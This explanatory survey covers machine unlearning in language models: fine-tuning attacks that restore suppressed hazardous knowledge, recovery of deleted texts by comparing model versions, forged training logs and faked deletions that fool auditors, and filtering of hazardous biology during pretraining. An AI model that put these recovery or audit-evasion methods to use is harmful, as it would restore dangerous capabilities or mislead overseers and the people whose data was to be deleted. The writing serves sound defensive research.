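*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the recovered knowledge doesn't come from the retraining examples. Training on a few samples from the forget set, or from related texts, fully restored the forgotten knowledge, while training on general Wikipedia text did not. Samples from one WMDP subject also restored knowledge of the other. Texts about computer security brought back answers about biology, which they can't have taught the model. More likely, unlearning had added one mechanism that suppressed knowledge of both subjects,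 and a little training on either subject disabled it.

### When the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues accept the RMU result as a sign of weak unlearning, but they object that many other tests add information to the model and then count it as something the model remembered.

One experiment used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before TOFU existed, so its training data did not include TOFU's invented authors. The researchers turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although these were about different people. The model had apparently picked up patterns in how TOFU's questions and answers are written. A model that had unlearned the facts could improve in the same way, and a tester would wrongly conclude that it still knew them.

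Their other main case is an attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens which, placed before any question, makes the unlearned model answer correctly. Łucki and colleagues had used it to reach about 55% on the biology questions. Feng and colleagues compared what the string could carry with what the answers require. Each token is one of about 32,000, and each answer is one of four options:

capacity of the string: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

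correct answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

So in principle the string could hold every answer the model got right. The second figure is, if anything, too high, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. In theory, an ideal code could raise accuracy from 25% to 55% with about 380 bits.

But having the capacity to hold the answers does not mean the string contains them. The attacker optimises it on fewer than ten questions, so the other answers would have to come from one of the models involved. They could come from the original model, because part of the attack's objective pulls the unlearned model's activations towards the original's.

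To show that a string can carry answers, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to memorise the biology test, then optimised a string on that copy using seven questions. When they gave the string to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string injected knowledge, but it may also have helped the model use biology it already knew. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

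Measured accuracy also depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. A tester can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, compare the probabilities of the answer texts, or let the model write freely. With the optimised string, accuracy was 53.9% by letter probabilities but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Fine-tuning restored the original accuracy by letter probabilities, but for models unlearned with NPO it did not restore accuracy by answer-text probabilities. Part of what a model regains in a relearning test may therefore be the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

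Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and disclose how much information an attack can add, and report results in several answer formats. They also suggest using tests of verbatim memorization only to show that unlearning has failed, because a model that can't reproduce a training text may still retain what it learned from it. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) examines the measures themselves, using more than 450 models for which researchers know whether the knowledge is present.

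### Facts that do not imply one another

Deeb and Roger had proposed a way around the objection a year earlier. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let Y be the true answer. If θ stands for the trained parameters and U for the unlearning procedure, the information is gone only if

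I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, the unlearned parameters would look no different if the organization had been founded in the other year or, in Marta's case, if her number had ended in other digits.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that reveal nothing about one another and unlearn all of them. They then fine-tune the model on 628 of the facts and test it on 157 others. If the model hides all the facts in the same way, practice on the first group should expose the second, but it can't teach them. The score compares the unlearned model with the original model after identical practice, so an improvement in exam technique alone doesn't count:

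recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

Researchers applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept the model useful. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. The years could still be recovered even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other knowledge to 25%.

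They also tested whether the attack can find hidden knowledge when it is certainly there. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. The unlearned birthdays were still in the first half, but the model answered only 35% of the questions about them correctly. Training the model on other unlearned birthdays raised this to 83%.

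The result was different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger taught the whole model random birthdays and then unlearned them, RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 28% if the original model answered 90% of four-option questions correctly. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse. The TOFU and MUSE benchmarks also add their facts by fine-tuning, so unlearning methods that hold up on them may fail on data from pretraining.

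The birthdays are also the only facts for which the test has a full control. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% after the same practice, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Historical events have no such control, because Llama 3 learned them in pretraining and nobody can train it again without them. Some of the events' years may be easier to work out from the others than random birthdays are. This is unlikely to explain recovery rates near 90%, but the most worrying results come from data without a full control.

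Phone numbers would suit this test well, since one person's number reveals almost nothing about another's. A company with 100 deletion requests could unlearn all the numbers, fine-tune a copy of the model on 80 of them and ask it for the other 20. If it gave any of those 20 correctly, the number was probably still in the model after unlearning, because a correct guess would be unlikely.

A negative result is weaker evidence. Deeb and Roger note that their attack could miss facts that are each hidden in a different place. It also can't test whether an ability such as programming has been removed, because training a model on one part of the ability teaches it the rest.

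### A control that never had the knowledge

The most direct way to check the first premise is to train a model without the knowledge, then compare how quickly it and an unlearned model learn that knowledge. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment of this kind from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used models small enough to train from scratch. For example, they trained one model on English and Korean and another on only English.

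Lee and Foote's team then trained the first model to imitate the outputs of the second. This is the best that unlearning can do by changing outputs alone, because the target is the behaviour of a model that never had the knowledge. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on the missing skill, the first regained it faster than the second learned it. Both models were fine-tuned on the same data, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

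The experiment also exposes a limit of benchmarks such as TOFU, which compare an unlearned model's outputs with those of a retrained model. Even if the outputs matched perfectly, the knowledge could still be in the unlearned model's parameters.

Fast recovery reveals less about single facts. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* describes related work in which measurements of models' internal states predicted how much each model would recover, but did not reliably predict which facts would return. A company might therefore learn that its model still contains many hidden phone numbers but be unable to tell whether Marta's is one of them.

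### Where the knowledge stays

If the knowledge is still in the parameters, it should be possible to find what blocks it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for such a block in publicly available models that other researchers had unlearned on WMDP's computer-security questions. Each neuron in these models adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds to the text. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Shone did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

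The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the detailed figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The methods hid the models' answers in two ways. With some, including those that looked most successful on the letter test, text about computer security triggered a disruption in the model's internal calculations. With others, the answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and the last layers then suppressed it. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (which was designed to resist fine-tuning) worked in this second way. They made neurons that respond to nearly all text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly,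 and in TAR's case up to hundreds of times.

Undoing small parts of these changes brought answers back. In several models, resetting a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state returned some of the suppressed answers to first place. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed a single direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations. The correct answer then ranked first for between 72% and 84% of questions, up from between 32% and 47%.

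Feng and colleagues' objection applies less to the single direction than to an optimised prompt. The direction is a long list of numbers and could in principle carry a lot of information, but the researchers derived it from the overall shift that unlearning caused, rather than by searching for whatever produced correct answers.

The unlearning losses may explain why the changes are so shallow. The forget loss measures only the model's outputs or, in RMU's case, the activations at one layer. A trigger or a push in the last layers is enough to satisfy it, and after that there is little pressure to change the layers where the facts are. A retain loss adds pressure to change as little as possible, which would explain why rounding so often restores the old parameters. But the retain loss isn't the whole explanation, because Deeb and Roger often recovered the facts even after unlearning without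 one.

Ordinary fine-tuning can hide facts in a similar way. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* found that when small models learned new facts, the activations for old and new subjects shifted together, which hid the old facts. Once a model had learned the new facts, the shift shrank and the old facts returned without further training on them. When the new subjects shared a feature that helped predict their answers, the shift and the forgetting persisted. The paper's main model is deliberately extreme, and it tested only one pretrained model, so the effect may be weaker in practice. Still, the result is a reason to repeat an unlearning test whenever a developer trains the model further.

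### Methods meant to last longer

Some developers have tried to make relearning difficult. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger tried many training settings on a RepNoise model supplied by its developers, and fine-tuned it to the same accuracy they reached with the original model. The developers of TAR, another such method, reported that it fails when an attacker trains only a small set of added parameters. A method can therefore look durable because the tester chose poor attack settings.

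A different approach changes which directions unlearning uses. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning fails because it mostly disturbs general features that the forgotten facts share with many other texts. Almost any related training repairs those features, and the facts return with them. A layer's gradient for one token is the product of its inputs a and its output gradients s. Sondej and Yang find the directions in which a and s vary most across texts, called the principal components, and remove them before forming the update:

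ΔW ∝ s̃ ãᵀ

Here ã and s̃ are what remains of a and s, so the update acts only through minor components, which are more specific to the facts. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method lowered accuracy after a fine-tuning attack at least 30 times as much as the best earlier method tested, with less damage to the model's general performance. The absolute drop may still be modest. If the earlier method had lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, 30 times as much would be 15 points, and a good part of the knowledge could remain.

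Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, comes closest to removing knowledge rather than hiding it. Lee and Foote's team first suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a model with an ordinary method, then trained a new network with random initial parameters to imitate that model. The new network behaved like the unlearned model but did not quickly relearn the suppressed skill. It had never trained on the forgotten material, so it could only have learned what remained in the unlearned model's outputs.

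Starting from random parameters takes a lot of computation, so the team also tried starting partway between the old network and a random one:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α n

where n is a list of random numbers. With α = 0, the hidden knowledge stays where it is, and with α = 1, nothing of the old network remains. Values in between damage the model, and imitation of the undamaged version repairs it. More noise made the forgetting more durable and the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

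That comparison comes from small models and artificial tasks, such as forgetting a language or a kind of arithmetic. The method also made unlearning more durable on WMDP, where there was no perfectly retrained model to compare against. For a large language model, a saving of 20–40% would still leave the company paying 60–80% of the cost of the retraining it wanted to avoid.

The first step also has to work well, because the new network imitates everything the unlearned model does. If that model still gives Marta's number once in fifty attempts, and the imitation training includes questions about her, the new network can learn the number from those answers.

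## What a deletion reveals and how an outsider could check it

Deleting Marta's number changes the model, and anyone who has both the old version and the new one can look for what changed. Take again the model that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Its parameter is 4, and after an exact deletion of the 10 it is 2. Someone who sees both values and knows how many numbers there were can work out the deleted one:

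4 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 10

Neither value gives it away alone. The subtraction is exact because the deletion was.

### Comparing two versions

Researchers knew about this risk before anyone studied it in language models. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* cites work from 2021 and 2024 that compared a model before and after unlearning to infer or reconstruct the deleted examples. *TRACE* (2026) describes how other researchers reconstructed deleted images from the change in an image classifier's parameters.

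In a language model, the difference appears in the probabilities. Suppose the correct next digit of Marta's number is 7, and the old model gives 7 a probability of 0.3 and 2 a probability of 0.4. After the deletion, 7 has a probability of 0.1 and 2 has 0.5. Both models give the wrong digit a higher probability, but only 7 became much less likely, which suggests that the deleted text contained it.

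Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested this on exact unlearning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a set of texts that included BBC news articles, then started again from the same pretrained model and left out 10% of the data. Their attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage and tried to recover the second half word for word. The attacker succeeded for 1.3% of the passages with the new model alone, 38.4% with the old model alone, and 43.8% with both. For the smaller Phi-1.5, using both models raised the share from 10.1% to 22.4%. On invented patient records, it rose from 14% to 21%.

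Most of the leak in the Llama test therefore came from the old model, which the attacker already had. The deletion worked very well against someone who has only the new version. Comparing the two versions added most when the old model had moderately memorized the texts, since a comparison can add little if the old model already reproduces them.

Heuristic unlearning leaks more information about what was deleted. *TRACE* describes an attack that starts with no knowledge of the deleted texts and uses the model's parameters from before and after the deletion. In tests on Llama 2 7B with six unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, the attack recovered 90% to 96% of the texts in full when the researchers removed eight at a time. The same search with only the old model recovered 7.5% to 37.5%. Removing 128 texts together still left more than 70% recoverable, so a company can't hide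 Marta's request just by processing it along with others.

The attack is weaker without access to the parameters. Using only the output probabilities of the two versions, it recovered 55% of the texts from a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on them five times, compared with 76% with full access. With four passes, the figure fell to 27.5%. A web page that appeared only once in training would presumably be much harder to recover.

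### Refusals that point to the secret

An attacker may not need the old model to learn what was deleted. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, attacked models that refuse questions about whatever they were meant to forget. The attack used only the text of the replies and a list of questions the model should still answer, some of them about the same people. By combining names and question types and looking for unusual refusals, it identified the forgotten person or pair every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions.

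It recovered the questions and not the answers, but a question alone can reveal private information. If a clinical assistant answers questions about a patient's appointments and refuses only those about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests that the patient has had such treatment. In Marta's case, a refusal would reveal little more than that she had asked for a deletion. The tests also involved finding one forgotten person or pair among the names in a benchmark, which is far easier than searching through everyone a commercial chatbot has information about.

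### What the defences cost

Wu and colleagues tried adding unrelated texts when they retrained, so that the old and new models would differ by more than the deletion. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text more than doubled the computation but reduced the leak only slightly. Adding enough noise to the retraining reduced the leak to roughly what could be learned from the old model alone, but the retrained model then performed barely better on the texts it was supposed to keep than the model had before any fine-tuning.

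In *TRACE*, adding noise during heuristic unlearning cut the average overlap between the reconstructed and deleted texts from 0.88 to 0.41, but the model also forgot less. Fine-tuning the model on other data afterwards helped somewhat, and exact retraining helped much more, although the attack still recovered a small fraction of the texts. Using differential privacy in the original training would limit what any comparison can reveal, but it would also reduce accuracy, as already described.

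The company can also withdraw the old version and stop giving out probabilities. This is easy and would block most of these attacks, unless somebody saved the earlier outputs. It comes too late for an open-weight model, because the company can't take back the copies people have downloaded. To counter attacks on refusals, the company could refuse every request for a private person's number with the same wording. That would hide who had asked for deletion, but it would also block numbers that people want others to find.

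### The same parameters from different data

Marta can't see inside the company, so she has to take its word that it deleted anything. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that even full access to the model's parameters would not prove that the deletion happened.

Suppose the company logs its training run, recording the parameters before and after each step and the batch of texts used in that step. An inspector can recompute any step and check that the result matches the log, allowing for small rounding differences between computers. Suppose the company then wants to pretend it never used the choir page. For each step that used the page, it looks for a batch without the page that has almost the same average gradient, and logs that batch instead. Every step still passes the check, and the log no longer shows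 any use of the page, even though the parameters haven't changed. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

It becomes easier with larger batches, because averages over many examples vary less. If individual gradients have variance σ² around their mean, the average over a batch of b examples satisfies

Pr[distance from the mean ≥ ε] ≤ σ² / (bε²)

so two large batches from the same source will probably have similar averages. On a small network for handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found replacements by random search. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps missed the logged parameters by about a millionth. They conclude that only the procedure can be audited, and that defining unlearning as closeness to a retrained model's parameters is a mistake.

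### How good a forgery has to be

The argument works only if the inspector tolerates some error, and an error of a millionth is small only if honest recomputation is no more precise. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the errors from forging and from honest recomputation on four networks with up to 5.7 million parameters. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the honest error in the two more precise number formats tested, and about 100 times in the coarser bfloat16 format. An inspector who knows the normal recomputation error would therefore notice the forgery.

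Replacing one example in a large batch is harder to detect. The forged error then ranged from about the size of the honest one to nearly 100,000 times as large, depending on the example and the stage of training. Developers of large language models typically use very large batches and bfloat16, the conditions that make forgery hardest to detect.

An inspector could refuse to accept any error. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues took this position and proved that existing forging methods can't achieve zero error. Recomputation on the same hardware and software can be exact, as Abdullah X's bit-for-bit replay also showed. It usually isn't exact on a different chip, so an honest developer would fail the check there if the error threshold were set too low.

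Forging is also hardest for the data that matters most. Suliman and colleagues found larger errors for examples the model predicted badly, since those have large gradients that are hard to reproduce with other examples. Marta's number is seven arbitrary digits, which are hard to predict the first time a model trains on them, and the most obvious substitute for a page with her number is another page with her number. Parameters still can't prove that a page wasn't used in training, but they can show that a deletion failed, because a model that recites her number still contains it.

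### Logged and attested training

A court that wants proof of the procedure could ask for the training log. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, notes two weaknesses. The log has to store the parameters at every step, which takes about 1.6 petabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 100,000 steps, at two bytes per parameter. The developer also controls the log and so can alter steps without retraining.

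Cryptography can reduce that control. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties it to one dataset without revealing the data. The developer then retrains the model without the deleted records and publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the committed model came from the committed data without seeing either. Trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that isolates the computation from the machine's owner, can serve a similar purpose.

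A dishonest developer could still pass the check by choosing batches that leave out Marta's page but make the new run follow the old one, then truthfully proving that it trained on them. To prevent this, *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifiable random function to pick the batches. The developer can't influence the function's choices, and others can check them.

Random batches don't solve the problem of copies. If Marta asks for the deletion of her bicycle ad and an exact copy stays in the dataset, the copy produces the same gradient and the proof is still valid. Wang and colleagues require the developer to compare the gradient of each remaining example with that of the deleted one and flag close matches. This could help even an honest company, since the comparison might find the copy that Marta missed.

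Such a proof would give a regulator strong evidence that a particular model came from a particular dataset. It would not show that the dataset was complete when the developer committed to it, or that the chatbot on the developer's website runs the model in the proof. The proof also requires actual retraining, and generating it takes far more computation than the retraining itself. *TrustErase* (2026) avoids some of these problems by having a verification authority carry out the initial training and hand out the secrets that later checks depend on. Everyone then has to trust the authority, and the authority has to be able to train the model.

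### Testing the outputs

Marta could also run a membership test after the deletion. A clear positive would be evidence that her page still affects the model, though any such test can give false positives. A negative would mean little, partly because the developer controls the model's answers.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested two ways to fake removal on image classifiers. To fake the removal of a whole category, they retrained only the last layer to give confused answers about it. To fake the removal of single pictures, they left the model unchanged and added a filter that recognised those pictures and returned answers the model had given for pictures it never trained on. Both methods fooled output-based checks about 97% of the time. The filter recognises only exact copies of the registered pictures, so a tester could probably get past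 it by altering a picture slightly. A chatbot filter that reacts to Marta's name would be harder to get around.

Planted records give clearer evidence that a model still retains the influence of deleted data. In Athena, a scheme that *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* mentions, users plant a backdoor in their data before training, so that a model trained on the data reacts to a secret pattern. If the model still reacts after the supposed deletion, the user has good evidence against the developer. But later work showed that a dishonest developer can cheat such schemes. A developer who finds the pattern could suppress the reaction and keep everything else the model learned from the data.

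### Inspectors with access to the model

An independent evaluator who can run the developer's code can test the unlearning method itself. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, the auditor trains a model on a random half of some candidate batches, unlearns that half, and guesses from the resulting model which batches were in that half. The more often the guesses are right over many runs, the higher the lower limit on the true ε. The limits were very small for the certified methods tested, but for heuristic ones, such as gradient ascent, they often exceeded 50, which is too high for any meaningful guarantee.

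A regulator could use such a result to reject a method, but a low limit doesn't prove that a method works. A developer could submit a good algorithm for the audit, then handle Marta's request with one that takes less computation. The audit also can't be used on the largest models because it requires repeated training.

Access to the finished model is more useful in her case. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on invented postcodes and other details of 400 people, then tried to make it forget some of them. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on other data, the model typically answered direct questions about the postcodes with nonsense. But unlearning had made the correct characters the least likely in the model's ranking, so the researchers could recover up to 97% of the postcodes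 by picking the lowest-ranked letter or digit at each position.

An evaluator could do this with Marta's number. In a model trained without it, each correct digit would rank last about one time in ten, and all seven would rank last about once in 10 million. Seeing all seven in last place would therefore be nearly conclusive evidence that the deletion failed. If the ranks were scattered, that would rule out only this way of hiding the digits, so the evaluator would also want relearning tests.

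Zhou and colleagues also propose a check that looks for positive signs of deletion. It compares the classifier's internal activations before and after the deletion, and accepts the deletion if they changed more for the deleted pictures than for similar ones that stayed. The check was correct in 98.9% of cases for whole categories and 94.9% for single pictures, and it rejected more than 99% of the faked deletions. Zhou and colleagues argue that faking such changes would take a lot of work, because the developer doesn't know which comparisons the inspector will make. But activations can change without the model losing the knowledge. RMU scrambles a language model's activations on purpose and leaves most of the facts recoverable, so it might well pass. The check also depends on the developer handing over the model it really uses.

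This kind of inspection and the attacks in *TRACE* both need the old model. *TRACE* points out that companies often keep old versions for audits. If a regulator requires a company to keep them as evidence, the company must also keep Marta's number. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that comparing versions makes membership tests more accurate even for people whose data stayed. The paper's experiments show that unlearning one subject can damage what a model knows about apparently unrelated ones. Somebody could exploit this by requesting deletions chosen to harm a third party, and an inspector who checked only the requested items would miss the damage.

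No check catches everything, so penalties have to make up for the cases that inspectors miss. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) treats an inspection as a statistical test and derives a lower bound on the probability that one inspection misses data the developer failed to delete. In its model, a developer who is caught pays a fine and must carry out the deletion. If an inspection has a 5% chance of catching a developer who skipped a deletion, and skipping it saves $1 million, a fine without forced deletion would have to exceed $20 million for cheating to lose money on average.

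## Removing hazardous knowledge

Marta's phone number is a few arbitrary digits on four web pages, and a model could hardly work it out from other text. Knowledge of how to make a virus spread more easily, by contrast, draws on thousands of papers, textbooks and lecture notes, most of them written for good reasons. A model may combine these sources into instructions that none of them contains. A developer can delete one paper about designing viruses and retrain, but as Bogen and colleagues point out, removal can't target a general concept such as "how to synthesize a toxic molecule".

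Removal also has a different purpose here, which is to prevent the model from helping someone build a weapon, or to increase the money, skill and data that person would need to get its help. Few people would mind if one virology paper had slightly shifted the parameters, whereas Marta wants her pages to leave no trace.

### Models behind an interface and models anyone can download

Most safeguards act on a model's outputs. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past these safeguards. The main argument for removing hazardous knowledge is that a jailbreak would gain users little if the model lacked that knowledge.

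How thorough the removal has to be depends on who holds the parameters. A company that serves its model through an interface can watch for suspicious requests, repair failed safeguards and close accounts. Suppression may then be enough to stop casual misuse, as long as users can't fine-tune the model without restrictions. With an open-weight model, anyone can train away the refusals and run the result unobserved, and the developer can't recall the copies. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) concludes that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, equivalent to retraining without the data, and that none of the method families it reviewed achieves this.

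Fine-tuning on five harmless texts brought back most of the biology that RMU had suppressed, but newer methods resist relearning better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, unlearned computer-security facts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned it on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. When the facts had been unlearned with RMU, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 28.7% to 54.6%, close to the original 57.6%. Their best combination of methods, which acts mainly on the less prominent directions in the activations, kept accuracy to 31.6% after fine-tuning and barely lowered the model's score on a general exam. The attack used a small set of benchmark facts, and a determined attacker could train on far more text.

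### Filtering before training

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dangerous areas of biology. The last 50 billion tokens were an "annealing" phase, which contained more instructional and specialist text.

The filter has two stages. First, a simple program searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents in the biology forget set of the WMDP benchmark. Documents with fewer than two of these terms were kept. The rest could go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish hazardous topics from ordinary biology and other text. Because the classifier processed only the documents flagged by the keyword search, it used an estimated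 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

The strictest version removed every document the keyword search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. A milder version filtered the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier on the annealing data, removing only 4.96% of those documents. Both models were then trained on some of the remaining text more than once to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens.

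Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but somewhat higher than models with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The researchers found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

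In the main test, O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on WMDP's hazardous documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. One would expect this if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and the filtered models had never learned it.

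This is still a small attack in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Their keyword list, attack texts and test questions all come from that benchmark, so the results are weaker evidence about hazardous biology that WMDP doesn't cover.

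Filtering may give much weaker protection when the removed data is easy to find. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can reverse filtering with relatively few resources in models trained on protein sequences. All the sequences in that study came from public sources, so an attacker would not face the data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues rely on.

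Developers can also actively suppress a subject during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and alternated ordinary training on the rest with gradient ascent on medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained only on the filtered data to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text. Stronger suppression made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

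Teaching the model falsehoods worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong information, then mixed the results into the annealing data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

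### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was included. Shumailov and colleagues had described this problem in 2024 and called it ununlearning, because a user can restore through the prompt the knowledge that the developer removed.

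The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract at hand, so the test mainly measured reading comprehension. It doesn't show that a model without knowledge of virology could plan an experiment from a set of papers. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person who can give a model a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model may add little. This argument seems less reassuring for long technical papers, which a novice might find but not understand.

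Filtering can't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in its prompt, but circuit breaking can, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given an abstract containing the information. No defence tested, including this combination, withstood fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract.

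### Confining a subject to removable parameters

A model can still learn from the hazardous documents that a filter misses. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that lets the model train on hazardous text but steers what it learns from that text into a chosen part of the network, which the developer later deletes.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a simple version called selective gradient masking. The developer splits the parameters into a small reserved part θ_F and the rest, θ_R. For a text labelled as hazardous, the training program computes the gradient as usual but applies only the reserved part of it:

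θ_F′ = θ_F − η ∇_F ℓ(x, θ)

θ_R′ = θ_R

When training on texts labelled as harmless, the program sets the parameters θ_F to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. It trains all the parameters on texts without a confident label. After training, the developer sets θ_F to zero permanently.

Deleting the reserved parameters also removes much of what the model learned from hazardous texts that had no label. Once the labelled texts have made these parameters specialise in the subject, similar texts mostly change them too, a process called absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish and then removing its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the deletion, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of that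 amount. A filter that missed the same tokens would have let the model learn from all of them. This percentage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything:

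| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filter for biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter for biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The training corpus contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so after masking, the model needed about two thirds of that amount again. Masking also preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the broader filter did, but the model needed about 5% more computation to learn everything else equally well.

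In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each subject. They trained modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 combinations. A hospital's model could keep the virology module while the public version omits it, and the developer could delete the modules before publishing a model's weights.

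To compare subjects and model sizes, Roland and colleagues convert each loss into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needed to reach this loss / its total training steps

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Even perfect filtering leaves a ratio well above zero, because much of a virology paper is ordinary English. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, and the ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew. When only half of the training data had labels, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

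These results are less complete than those of *Deep Ignorance*. The fine-tuning attack on GRAM used about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out dangerous tasks. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

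### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic reported in 2025 that they filter their pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues complained at the time that no developer of a leading model had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the effect.

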